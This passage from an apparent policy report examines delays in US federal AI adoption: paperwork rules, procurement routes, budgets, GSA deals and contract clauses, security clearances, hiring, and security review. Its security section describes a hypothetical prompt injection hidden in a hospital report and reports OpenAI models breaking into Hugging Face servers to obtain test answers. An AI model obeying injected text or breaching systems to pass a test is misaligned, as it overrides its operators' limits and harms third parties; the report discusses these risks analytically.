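The Paperwork Reduction Act, an older law, can cause a much longer delay than any of the AI memoranda. It generally requires agencies to seek public comment and OMB's approval before putting the same questions to 10 or more people or organizations outside the federal government, even if answering is voluntary. This process can take six to nine months, according to Brookings.

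The crisis team does not need this approval to buy the tool, test it on reports it already has, or ask federal analysts what they think of it. It would probably need approval to send 50 hospitals a new standard form to make their reports easier for the tool to merge. Collecting the feedback that M-25-21 calls for may also need approval, and OMB advises agencies to ask whether their surveys need clearance.

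Six months would be far too long in a fast AI emergency, but the Act has an emergency procedure. An agency head can ask OMB for quick approval if, for example, the normal process would probably lead to public harm. This approval is valid for up to 180 days. The team could also get its form approved in advance, since a normal approval can last three years.

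## Contracts and budgets: how long buying AI takes

An agency that already has a suitable contract can order an AI tool in days, while one that starts a new purchase usually needs months. Officials could do most of the extra work before an emergency begins. The government has added more fast ways to buy AI since 2025, but agencies that use them often have to accept terms that somebody else negotiated.

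### An ordinary purchase

Suppose the civilian crisis team wants to buy its incident-merging tool through a new contract worth about $2 million a year. The team writes down what it needs, such as a tool that merges reports from 500 hospitals and flags contradictions. The team and the contracting officer then do market research to learn which companies sell such a tool and whether an existing contract covers it. If none does, they write a plan with a cost estimate, a schedule and a method for choosing the winner, and the agency's lawyers and managers review the plan.

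Next the agency issues a solicitation (a public request for offers) and gives companies time to respond. A panel scores the offers against the criteria in the solicitation, and the contracting officer may negotiate with the leading bidders before signing with one. Competition holds down the price, and the published criteria make it harder for an official to favor a friend's company.

A losing bidder can protest to GAO, which generally has 100 days to decide. A prompt protest normally stops work on the contract in the meantime, unless the agency finds that the need is too urgent to wait. On August 15, 2025, Ask Sage, which sells access to AI models, protested GSA's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and GAO's decision was due on November 24, according to Centre Law Group's *GSA’s $1 or Less AI Deals*. A protest of that length would outlast an emergency with 60 days of warning.

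### How long an award takes

The government's official measure runs from the solicitation to the signed contract. GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2024) gives these median times, in days, for Pentagon contracts and orders:

| Value | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 to under $50 million | 36 | 36 | 31 | 29 |
| $50 million or more | 185 | 223 | 250 | 255 |

The 29-day median for a purchase the size of a $2 million tool excludes all the planning before the solicitation and mixes new contracts with orders on existing ones. OFPP (2021), the procurement policy office within OMB, told agencies to record an order as taking zero days if its price was already set and nothing needed negotiating. These orders lower the median, so it is a poor guide to how long a purchase takes when a team has to run a competition.

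*Procurement Administrative Lead Time*, a planning guide from a Marine Corps Installations West contracting office, is probably closer to what the crisis team would face. It starts counting earlier, when the office accepts a complete request. The guide allows 150 days for commercial services worth up to $7 million, more than four times the 35 days of lead time in the earlier example, and 365 days for anything above $50 million. These are one office's planning times, not a record of how long purchases took.

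In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) say that a contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) can take two years to award. They blame market research requirements and an approval process that can last a year. The model the agency chose may be several generations old by the time such a contract is signed.

### Finding the money

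Agencies start preparing a budget about 18 months before the fiscal year, which begins on October 1. They draft their requests in the spring and summer, OMB reviews them in the fall, and the president sends a budget to Congress early the next year. A team that thought of its tool in December 2026 would already have missed most of the work on the 2028 budget. Its first realistic chance would be fiscal year 2029, which begins in October 2028, 22 months later. Congress often finishes appropriations late, and the stopgap laws it passes in the meantime generally don't let agencies start new projects.

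The team would look for money the agency already has. Congress provides much technology funding for broad purposes, so a manager can often pay for a $2 million tool by postponing something else. Moving larger sums may require approval from congressional committees. The budget cycle therefore hinders the purchase of one modest tool less than it hinders the preparation that would make the tool useful, such as cleaning up the agency's data, hiring engineers, or paying for a second model that staff may never need.

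Congress created the Technology Modernization Fund in 2017 to pay for technology projects outside the usual budget cycle. An agency sends a proposal to a board of federal technology officials. If the board approves it, the agency receives money in stages as it meets milestones, and usually has to repay at least part of what it receives. This helps agencies replace old systems when they can't afford to do so in a single year. It would help much less in an emergency, because an agency needs a detailed plan before it can apply. The fund is also small compared with federal technology spending, and its founding law set its authority to make new awards to expire in December 2025 unless Congress renewed it.

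### Routes around a new contract

The quickest way to buy AI is usually to place an order on an existing contract. If the tool the crisis team needs is in GSA's catalog of pre-negotiated contracts, the Multiple Award Schedule, the contracting officer can skip much of the process.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract for a generative AI tool that helped communities write plans for reducing disaster damage. Its officials told GAO that they could not meet key deadlines with a new contract. They then found that the existing contract's terms did not let them require the vendor to test the tool after the award. By February 2026 FEMA had retired the tool. GAO does not say why, so FEMA might have retired it even with better testing.

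GSA's OneGov agreements offer general-purpose models through the same catalog. GSA says it started these deals because agencies wanted to try new technology before committing to a lengthy purchase. In FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*, a GSA official said that by May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, giving about 3.4 million people access.

GSA also runs USAi, a shared platform that gives agencies access to several companies' models. Agencies used it for free until September 2026. In return for the new fees, GSA intends to handle all the buying and testing, according to Bracken (2026), in *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?*. The testing may help the crisis team more than the discount, because GSA runs the leading models through the same tests over time, which could show the team that a new version had become worse at some task.

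A commercial solutions opening suits an agency that knows its problem but not what to buy. The agency might announce that it cannot reconcile hospital reports fast enough, invite companies to pitch solutions, and then negotiate with those whose pitches look best. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, has used this method for years and aims to go from pitch to award in 60 to 90 days.

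The Defense Innovation Unit usually signs an other transaction agreement (OTA), which is mostly exempt from the FAR. Only agencies authorized by Congress can sign OTAs, and the Pentagon can use them for research, prototypes and follow-on production. Under an OTA, the two sides can negotiate terms such as intellectual property more freely, and the company doesn't have to set up a special accounting system for government work. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was one of four OTAs the department signed with leading AI companies that July. But GAO warns that agencies using OTAs risk having less accountability and transparency than under the FAR.

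For the incident-merging tool, the main routes compare roughly as follows:

| Route | What the team must do first | Time to a signed agreement | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| New contract | Research the market, plan and hold a contest | About five months by the Marine Corps guide, or up to two years by the VA officials' account | A protest could add more than three months |
| Order on an existing contract | Find a contract whose scope covers the tool | Days if the price and terms are fixed, weeks if vendors compete for the order | The team inherits terms written for other purposes |
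| OTA prototype | Belong to an agency with OTA authority and define a prototype | Two to three months, if the agency meets the Defense Innovation Unit's target | Less transparency, and wider use may need a second agreement |

Only an order on an existing contract fits within 35 days, and the team would still need an authorization to operate (ATO). The slower routes are useful before an emergency. A team could try a specialized tool under an OTA this year, learn what terms it needs, and then get the tool onto a contract that several agencies can use. In an emergency, each agency could then buy the tool by placing an order.

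### What GAO learned from 13 purchases

GAO's 2026 audit is the most detailed public account of how agencies buy AI. Between October 2024 and April 2026, GAO interviewed officials at the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and at GSA. It also examined 13 AI purchases across all of these agencies except Commerce, and read 44 related contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025. GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, so they can show what kinds of problems occur but can't be used to estimate how common those problems are.

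Officials at all five agencies described trouble in six areas:

- finding technical experts to help with the purchase;
- protecting government data and settling who owns what;
- buying on schedules that suit the speed of AI development;
- defining requirements and contract terms;
- testing AI before and after the award;
- understanding prices and total cost.

FEMA had a working AI tool for assessing disaster damage from aerial images, but it could not share the tool's findings with state governments and other federal agencies because it had not obtained certain data rights when it signed the contract. A crisis team that made the same mistake might produce an accurate timeline of an attack but have no right to send it to hospitals.

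The Army rejected one company's AI targeting software for the XM-30, a new infantry combat vehicle, because of its price. The company offered it at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, so the license fees alone would have come to more than $500 million a year for the whole fleet. The Army is looking for a cheaper kind of license. It had time to do so because no emergency was forcing it to accept the offer.

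GAO's main finding was that the four agencies whose purchases it examined did not systematically record what they learned. FEMA's staff knew that the damage model did not reliably distinguish types of dwellings and told the vendor, but never documented the problem. FEMA then kept the vendor for another 12 months, during which other staff using the contract might not have known about the weakness. VA likewise dropped a suicide-prevention tool in January 2023 without recording why it had not been worth the cost, although VA was buying other tools for the same purpose.

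OMB had told agencies in memorandum M-25-22 to share such lessons through a GSA repository, but agency policies did not require anyone to collect them. GAO recommended that each of the four agencies add this requirement. All four agreed, and Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026. This modest reform could save an emergency team a good deal of time. Officials at every agency said they had to work out on their own how to buy AI and would have liked contract terms that another agency had already checked.

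### The FAR rewrite and defense law

In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to limit the FAR to provisions that are required by statute or needed for simplicity, effective buying, or economic and national security. The council that maintains the FAR issued new text part by part, and agencies began using it before the formal rules existed. The first formal proposals came out in June 2026 and covered 17 parts of the FAR, according to the Coalition for Government Procurement's *Friday Flash* (2026). They include the parts on competition, planning, market research and emergency purchases.

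The new text generally directs agencies to buy commercial products where they can and, in some circumstances, to use the catalog and other government-wide contracts, which steers the crisis team toward the fastest route. The text cannot remove the basic duty to hold a competition or a bidder's right to protest, because both come from statutes that only Congress can change.

Agencies could also save time by using AI to compare bids, but no federal acquisition rule covers this, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). Until one does, a contracting officer who relies on a model's scores may give a losing bidder an argument for a protest.

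The annual defense act that became law in December 2025 put groups of related programs under single executives with broader authority. Companies may have to give the Pentagon certified cost data on contracts above a certain value, which the act raised to $10 million. Ordinary commercial software was already largely exempt from this requirement, so the act probably matters more for custom systems like the XM-30's targeting software than for a tool already on sale.

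### GSA's AI clause

GSA issued its AI contract clause as a deviation from its own buying rules, and the clause took effect on October 19. The deviation let contracting officers use the clause before any formal rulemaking, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The clause applies when the government buys a large language model, or a product in which one is a material feature, and government data passes through it. GSA planned to add the clause to its catalog contracts in November, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

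A standard clause in the catalog could spare the crisis team the problem FEMA had, an existing contract with no useful AI terms. The clause lets the government run automated tests on the model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and suspend use of the model at any time. The vendor must report a serious violation of the clause within 72 hours, and must report within seven calendar days any change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the model perform worse. The seven-day deadline is a little faster than FedRAMP's 10 business days for an ordinary new model, but it doesn't apply to a new model that the vendor believes is better in every way.

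The clause could also slow small vendors. They must pass its terms to subcontractors that handle government data, and they remain responsible for vetting those subcontractors. GSA relaxed the rules on foreign control for models whose code and training data are public, but not for open-weight models, whose developers publish only the finished model. A small company might well build an incident-merging tool on an open-weight model because it is cheap and can run on isolated machines. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, called the obligations in an earlier draft unworkable for developers of open-weight models.

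Most published reactions expressed relief. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman used that word to welcome GSA's removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles", which she considered unworkable. She also welcomed a clearer definition of the government data that vendors must protect. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the final version a significant improvement but thought officials could still use its language on objectivity to put political pressure on a vendor.

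The clause lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content", but Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that nobody knows what that phrase means. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, said that parts of the clause could still keep technology companies out of the government market. Hickok had similarly complained that an earlier draft looked like a contract for custom defense work. The later changes answer some of this criticism, but a company that sells mostly to private customers may still decide that a small government order isn't worth the legal work.

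### Low prices and later dependence

Before OneGov, an agency paid $191 per user for a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, a GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. In August 2025 the price fell to $1 for a whole agency. Anthropic offered Claude on similar terms, and Google charged 47 cents for Gemini.

Tillipman argued that such prices hide the real costs, which come later. Employees build their work around a product and dread moving, so the agency has little bargaining power when the offer ends. She pointed out that the FAR warns against vendors that price below cost to win a customer. Ask Sage claimed in its protest that the deals avoided competition and would lead to lock-in, according to Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025). Ask Sage had a commercial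 interest in the outcome, but its point about competition is fair, because a small company with a better crisis tool will struggle to get a trial if managers can have a famous chatbot for a dollar.

GSA replies that central deals give the government more bargaining power than dozens of separate ones. It credits OneGov's AI agreements with about $1.4 billion in savings but does not explain the calculation in its announcement. If GSA compared the deals with full prices, the figure includes money that many agencies would never have spent.

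The first renewals were milder than critics had feared. Under OpenAI's new agreement, which runs from October 2026 to the end of 2028, agencies pay half price for what they use, with no minimum. OpenAI also waived its usual fee of $15 per user per month (FedScoop, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). In late October, Anthropic agreed to a 40 percent discount on usage (Wilkinson 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google's offer expired on November 15, and GSA's website did not show an extension to February 2027 until two days later (Will 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

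Paying by use suits a crisis tool because an idle model costs almost nothing. But Wilkinson notes that analysts find these costs hard to predict, and an emergency would make them harder to predict. Suppose a team normally spends $2,000 a month, has $30,000 left on its order, and uses the model 50 times as much during an attack. It would run out of money in about nine days, and the contracting officer could not lawfully commit more than the agency had available. A team can avoid this by setting aside money for a surge when it places the order.

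An agency's reliance on a model seems to depend less on the first year's price than on how deeply staff build the model into their systems. GSA had been paying almost nothing for Claude and dropped it in a day, while the Pentagon, which had built Claude into its classified work, needed more than seven months. The cheap deals therefore look worthwhile for general chatbots, because they give staff a capable model before an emergency. The risk of dependence grows when an agency connects that model to its own data and procedures.

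## Security clearances, hiring and skills

An agency with the right contract can order an AI tool in days, but it cannot get cleared engineers or trained analysts that quickly. A contractor's first secret clearance takes more than six months on average, and the government has advertised few jobs requiring AI expertise since it cut its workforce in early 2025. Where officials already have access to general chatbots, a lack of skills probably now limits useful work more than approvals do. Approvals are still the bigger obstacle for a new tool on a classified network, and some of the slowest are personnel approvals, such as security clearances.

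### Clearing a person

Suppose the Pentagon crisis team runs its incident-merging tool on a secret network, and the vendor wants to send an engineer who has never held a clearance. The engineer fills in a long questionnaire on topics such as jobs, finances and foreign contacts. Investigators check the answers against records and may interview people who know the engineer. An official called an adjudicator then weighs the evidence and decides whether the engineer is eligible for a clearance. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) calls these phases initiation, investigation and adjudication. The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) performs about 95 percent of the government's background investigations.

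The average time, in days, depends on whom one counts and how:

| Group and measure | Top secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors, all cases, latest figures | 243 | 197 |
| Contractors, fastest 90 percent, late 2025 | 227 | 156 |
| All staff, fastest 90 percent, early 2026 | 148 | 85 |
| Government target for all staff | 75 | 40 |
| All staff, preliminary decision only, spring 2026 | 24 | 11 |

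DCSA presented the latest contractor figures to an industry committee, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruiting and news site for cleared workers. The site's *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gives the late 2025 figures. The figures for all staff come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) by the Performance Accountability Council, a group of senior officials in charge of vetting reform. The council uses broader categories that include some sensitive jobs without clearances.

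The contractor average for all cases is the best guide to the engineer's wait, and it is far longer than the 35 days of lead time in the earlier example. This average does not prove that waits grew during 2026, because DCSA used to leave out the slowest tenth of cases. If nine cases take 100 days and the tenth takes 600, the old average is 100 days and the new one is 150. The figures for all staff are a poor guide for contractors because they include very many military recruits, as ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) points out.

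Older figures are even less reliable. GAO checked data from seven agencies for spring 2024 and found that 86 percent of the timeliness figures were inaccurate, a third by 20 percent or more. Much of what officials told Congress and the public between 2020 and 2024 made the process look faster than it was. Agencies have since corrected the main error in their calculations.

In June 2026 DCSA said AI was taking background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). That can only be true of parts of the process, since the investigation alone averages 97 days for a contractor's top secret clearance. Adjudication now takes even longer, at 126 days for top secret and 117 for secret. If AI made investigations instant and changed nothing else, a contractor's secret clearance would still take about 138 days.

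### Interim access and borrowed staff

About 80 percent of new staff can start work before the final decision, after a preliminary one based on a clean questionnaire, fingerprints and quick record checks, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The council had data from only about half of agencies, so this share is uncertain.

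Even after starting work, the engineer would need an interim clearance to see classified information. This gives temporary access while the investigation continues. It might arrive within 35 days if the early checks find nothing worrying. If they turn up large debts or close ties to a foreign government, the engineer will probably have to wait for the full process.

Borrowing someone who already has a clearance should be faster. DCSA takes about two days to authorize a cleared person's move within the Pentagon. Moves between agencies are much less predictable, even though government policy generally requires agencies to accept each other's clearances. In MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2026), contractors described waits of days to more than a year. Some agencies add their own checks or require a new polygraph.

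MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, relied mainly on companies that bear the cost of these delays, so its examples may be worse than is typical. But they suggest that a crisis team should find out which agencies will accept its engineers before it needs to send them.

### What Trusted Workforce 2.0 has changed

The government launched Trusted Workforce 2.0 in 2018 to make vetting faster and more consistent. The biggest change so far is continuous vetting, in which automated checks flag events such as arrests soon after they happen. Agencies used to reinvestigate cleared staff only every few years, so they could take years to learn of an arrest. At the end of June 2026, DCSA stopped offering those periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions.

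The alerts also prompt investigations, and the number of these pending rose from 9,000 to 27,000 during spring 2026. The military and other agencies were also requesting more investigations. The Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026) reports that DCSA cut its total backlog by 56 percent during 2025, to about 117,000 cases. The backlog fell to 98,000 in January 2026 but grew again by the summer, to 121,000 according to one council document and 152,000 according to another.

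An unresolved alert can also stop a cleared engineer from moving to a new contract. ClearanceJobs reported that contractors had complained to DCSA about having no reliable way to know when it would resolve an alert. A vendor's only cleared expert on a model could therefore be unavailable for an unknown period, even if the alert turned out to be a mistake.

Other parts of the reform are moving slowly. In April 2026 the FBI became the first agency approved to investigate people under the new standards, and the rest have until September 2027 to switch. The computer system meant to support the reform is also due in fiscal year 2027, but GAO found that it lacked a reliable schedule. The Performance Accountability Council rated progress "fair" on three of its four goals and "poor" on managing risk. Doubleday reports in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 a mixed bag for agencies, contractors so far* that the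 45 agencies and 626 contractors GAO surveyed saw some improvements but were lukewarm about the reform overall.

### Clearing an AI company

The vendor needs its own clearance. DCSA tells applicants that it cannot predict how long this will take, according to *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide on a job board for cleared workers. Some applications fail at the start because the sponsor has not shown that the company needs access to classified information.

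The check on foreign ownership is a large part of the wait. The company spends an average of 138 hours filling in a form about its foreign owners, investors, contracts and suppliers. MITRE found that approval then took 40 weeks on average, and three interviewees reported waits of about two years.

AI start-ups may find this form especially hard. Many raise money from venture capital funds, which may not want to reveal their own investors. A start-up may also take on new investors during DCSA's review and then have to revise its answers. Companies that already have clearances must report significant changes in their foreign ties within 30 days. An industry representative asked DCSA for more time in March 2026, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *NISPPAC Public Meeting Report* (2026).

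The check has a good purpose, because a foreign investor with enough influence could press a company to reveal military secrets. Foreign ties do not necessarily disqualify a company, because it can agree to measures that limit its foreign investors' influence. About 3 percent of the roughly 10,000 cleared companies and sites operate under such measures.

In its June 2026 plan, DCSA (2026) promised to finish 90 percent of company clearance and foreign-ownership reviews within 14 days of receiving a complete application, one-twentieth of the average MITRE found. DCSA expects a new computer system, due by September 2027, to make this possible. Even if DCSA met this target, a company would still need time to find a sponsor and prepare its application.

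DCSA may also lack the staff to do it. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) found that DCSA carried out fewer than 40 percent of its required inspections of contractors' sites and that it struggled with a small workforce and inadequate technology.

### Which of the vendor's staff need clearances

Most people at an AI company do not need clearances. The company must obtain them for its senior manager, its security officer, the official in charge of guarding against insider threats, and anyone who will see classified information. For the crisis team's tool, this last group includes engineers who install the model on the secret network, read its logs or adapt it using secret reports. Researchers who train the underlying model on unclassified data do not need clearances.

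This division of labor can fail when the model makes mistakes. Suppose the tool starts treating two hospitals owned by the same company as one. The cleared engineer can see the secret reports that trigger the error but may not know why the model makes it. The researcher who would know might be a Canadian or Indian citizen, because AI companies recruit worldwide. The government generally gives clearances only to US citizens. It can give a foreign expert limited access for a particular project, but rarely does.

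The engineer could try to reproduce the error with invented, unclassified reports and send those to the researcher. This would probably work if the hospitals' similar names caused the confusion. It might not work if the error appeared only in the real reports, or if even describing the problem would reveal classified information. A vendor can reduce this risk by having at least one person on its cleared team who knows the model well, though it can request clearances only for staff who will need classified access.

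### The shortage of secure rooms

Cleared staff also need an approved place to work. For the most sensitive intelligence, this is a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), a space the government has accredited as secure against eavesdropping and intrusion. Contractors told MITRE that accreditation took from several months to more than a year, and that waits for similar rooms could differ greatly depending on which regional office reviewed them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces* describes access to secure facilities as a major obstacle for start-ups, and proposes that the Pentagon test shared offices for cleared small companies and universities.

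The Pentagon says it has enough SCIFs in total. MITRE did not verify this, but if it is true, many of the rooms must be in the wrong places or closed to the people who need them. Pentagon policy allows different programs to share a SCIF, but the four companies that gave MITRE figures waited an average of 10 weeks for approval, and the longest reported wait was 52 weeks. One program decided to build a new server room, with its own ventilation and power, because it could not get approval in time to share an existing one in the same building. Even when a team gets permission to share a room, its engineers may lack permission to use the computer network inside.

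On September 3, 2026, the Pentagon announced a plan for about 50 mobile SCIFs around the country. These could help a small AI vendor that has a company clearance but no secure room of its own. Burkhart, McCarthy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities for Cleared Contractors* that the plan would not help a company without a clearance, and that it is unclear whether companies will have to pay.

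### Federal AI hiring and the 2025 cuts

Agencies also need their own experts to choose tools, test them and challenge vendors' claims. Brookings estimated how many such people the government was seeking by counting federal technical job listings that explicitly mentioned AI. It found a little more than 1,600 among more than 56,000 listings since 2016, or just under 3 percent. The yearly number rose from zero in 2016 to 184 in 2021 and 318 in 2024, when it was about 8 percent of technical listings.

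Much of the later growth came from a hiring drive that President Biden began with an executive order in October 2023. Officials expected it to bring in about 250 people by summer 2024 and planned to hire 500 more by September 2025. The Trump administration's workforce cuts began before that deadline. Many of the new AI staff were especially vulnerable to the cuts because agencies can dismiss employees more easily during probation, which lasts up to three years in some agencies. Brookings could not determine how many of the new staff left.

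Between the start of 2025 and Brookings' report in April 2026, agencies posted only 160 listings for full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. They may have hired more or fewer people than that, because one listing can lead to several hires or none, and some recent listings for jobs meant to speed up AI adoption did not mention AI. The 160 also seem to meet a stricter test than the 1,600, which only had to mention AI. Still, 160 is very few for a government that has made AI adoption a priority.

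Contractors make up for some of the shortage. They were involved in 72 percent of the deployed AI uses for which agencies reported who developed them. But an agency that relies on a vendor's engineers still needs an employee who can tell when the vendor is wrong.

The administration's main answer is the US Tech Force, which recruits technologists from industry and elsewhere for two years of government service. Brookings described it as newly announced and gave no number of recruits, so there is little basis for saying it has replaced the people who left. Brookings also argues that such programs need permanent technical staff alongside the temporary recruits, because otherwise much of what each group learns is lost when it leaves.

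Hiring more people also takes up existing staff's time. *Government AI Hire, Use, Buy (HUB) Roundtable Series* (Hague, Roisman and colleagues, 2025) reports that one participant at a December 2024 roundtable urged government managers to prioritize AI hiring in their own schedules. Another argued that new hires would stay only if they had fulfilling work and help with red tape.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend hospitals and power companies against cyberattacks, lost staff in 2025 and is now trying to rebuild. In September 2026, it had roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). CISA would have had to respond to an AI-driven attack on hospitals that month without them.

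### From access to useful work

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, Kelley reported. That was more than half of the roughly 3 million people it serves, seven months after it launched. But people with access to a capable model can still find it slow to use for a particular job.

Suppose a military analyst needs to merge 60 hospital reports using a chatbot that cannot access the system where they are stored. The analyst has to open each report, remove anything the chatbot may not receive, paste in the rest and check the result. At four minutes per report, this takes four hours. A tool with direct access to the reports might produce a draft in minutes, leaving the analyst most of the four hours to check it.

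The version of ChatGPT added to the portal in August could help the analyst summarize the reports, but the analyst would still spend most of the task copying them. Connecting the chatbot to the reports would require another approval, an engineer to build the connection, and someone who knew how the data was organized.

### Whether people or approvals matter more

The best way to tell whether missing approvals or a lack of skilled people is limiting AI use is to look at tools that agencies have already approved. GenAI.mil and GSA's OneGov deals have given millions of officials access to general-purpose models. Where these officials still make little use of the models, a lack of training, usable data or engineers is a more likely reason than a missing approval. On unclassified networks, a lack of skilled people therefore probably limits the use of general chatbots more than approvals do.

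The answer is different for a specialized tool that is new to government. Even a skilled crisis team cannot load confidential reports into a cloud service without an authorization to operate (ATO). On a classified network, the team also depends on the vendor's clearances, and the foreign-ownership check alone can take longer than every other step. A missing clearance is both a shortage of people and a slow approval. A slow ATO is also partly a shortage of people, because an agency with more people who can assess AI systems would probably finish it sooner.

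In a fast AI emergency, a crisis team would have to rely mostly on people who already had accounts, clearances and some practice. An agency can test now whether it has enough such people by measuring how long its analysts take to produce a correct timeline from old hospital reports, using the AI tools they already have.

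## Whether faster approval weakens security

The evidence so far suggests that faster approval does little harm to security in itself, because much of the time in the old reviews was spent waiting. Cutting the staff who examine products and read vendors' reports probably does more harm. Neither the old process nor the new one tests much for dangers specific to AI.

### What security review looks for

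An assessor examining the crisis team's incident-merging tool would look for a few common failures, starting with hospital reports that the wrong people can open. Agencies make this mistake too. In April 2025, auditors warned GSA that every user of its Google Drive, including contractors, could open blueprints of a high-profile federal building (GSA Office of Inspector General, 2025, *Assessment of GSA's Management and Performance Challenges*).

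The assessor would also check whether information can leak after it enters the tool. Hundreds of thousands of private conversations with the chatbot Grok turned up in Google searches in 2025, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) noted in a letter to the Pentagon.

An intruder can also get into the tool through the company that hosts it or the company that makes its model. The GSA Office of Inspector General found that attackers hit the corporate networks of at least three GSA vendors between January 2024 and June 2025.

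Finally, the assessor would ask how quickly the vendor fixes flaws. AI has made it much harder to fix them quickly. In April 2026 alone, Anthropic's Mythos model found 90 critical bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing software, according to a ProPublica story by Renee Dudley. A Microsoft manager said the model was finding bugs faster than engineers could patch them.

### What it mostly leaves untested

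Language models receive both instructions and data as text and can confuse the two. An attacker who controlled one hospital's email could add a sentence to that hospital's report telling the tool to leave out every other hospital. The report would arrive through an approved connection, and the tool would have permission to read it, so the usual checks would find nothing wrong.

A secure tool can still be unreliable. For example, it might encrypt every report but wrongly show the team that a hospital has power. Only OMB's separate rules for high-impact AI require agencies to test for such errors.

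The third danger is that a model pursues its task in ways its operators would forbid. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers to find the answers to a test. OpenAI said the evidence suggested that the models were trying to complete the test, not to do harm. An assessor would have learned little about whether the models would do this by checking OpenAI's passwords and encryption.

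Ordinary security measures still limit the damage. If the tool can only read reports and draft text, a manipulated model can mislead an analyst but can't shut down a hospital's systems. This protection can also fail. OpenAI's models escaped through an unknown flaw in one of the few services they could reach, according to Nextgov's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026).

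### Nearly five years on one Microsoft product

The clearest evidence that a slow review can fail is FedRAMP's review of GCC High, a version of Microsoft's Office software for sensitive government data. In March 2026, the news organization ProPublica reconstructed that review from internal documents and interviews.

In 2020 the reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where it encrypted and decrypted data moving between servers. Microsoft never gave them the detail they wanted, even for email alone. FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023. By then its staff had spent 480 hours on it over three and a half years, or about 12 weeks' work for one person.

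Meanwhile, agencies could use GCC High. The Justice Department adopted it in 2020, other agencies followed, and Justice officials pressed FedRAMP to approve it. A new FedRAMP team tried again in 2024. It finished reviewing only two of the product's many services but found fundamental problems, including in how Microsoft scanned for flaws and fixed them. The team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still certified GCC High on December 26, 2024, with conditions and a warning to agencies, largely because refusing would have disrupted the agencies already using it.

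Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided comprehensive documentation and had since met the conditions. John Bergin, who represented the company in the review, admitted that its drawings always lacked something but said that FedRAMP had no standard for them. A former reviewer said that Coalfire and Kratos, the two outside assessors Microsoft had hired, privately told FedRAMP that they could not get the information they needed. Kratos said that it would never approve a product it could not fully vet, and Coalfire did not answer questions. GSA did not answer questions about GCC High either, but said that it had since strengthened FedRAMP's oversight.

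ProPublica does not show that anyone broke into GCC High because of these gaps. In 2023, however, Chinese hackers stole senior officials' emails from GCC, a cheaper version that FedRAMP had also certified.

The case supports shortening reviews but gives little reason to make them less thorough. One reviewer told Justice officials that the team found a problem every time it managed to see inside the product. The delay did harm because the product became too widely used to refuse during the review. A quick refusal in 2020 would have protected agencies better than the reluctant approval in 2024. A crisis team that starts using a tool during a long review could end up in the same position, and would find the tool even harder to give up during an attack.

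### Foreign engineers on Pentagon systems

Reviewers can also miss what a vendor leaves out of its paperwork. In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems. The Pentagon did not let foreign engineers work on these systems directly, so Microsoft hired Americans with security clearances, called digital escorts. The engineers described each job, and the escorts copied their commands into the Pentagon's cloud. ProPublica found that escorts often lacked the expertise to notice a harmful command.

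The security plan Microsoft gave the Pentagon did not mention foreign engineers, according to a copy ProPublica obtained. Microsoft had said it disclosed the arrangement and monitored it tightly, but it declined to comment on the omissions. Within days of the first story, the company stopped using China-based engineers for Pentagon work.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers "from any country" should never have access to Pentagon systems, ProPublica reported. The rules that followed in September were narrower, banning staff based in China and requiring vendors to keep records of maintenance by other foreign engineers, according to ProPublica. Nobody has shown publicly that an engineer misused the access. Senator Tom Cotton asked the Pentagon to disclose any incidents it found, Stephen Nellis of Reuters reported.

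A crisis team might be tempted to do the same. If its cleared engineer could not work out why the tool kept merging two hospitals, the quickest fix would be to type in whatever commands an uncleared researcher at the vendor suggested. That is reasonably safe only if the engineer understands each command, and a clearance doesn't guarantee this.

### Objections to FedRAMP 20x

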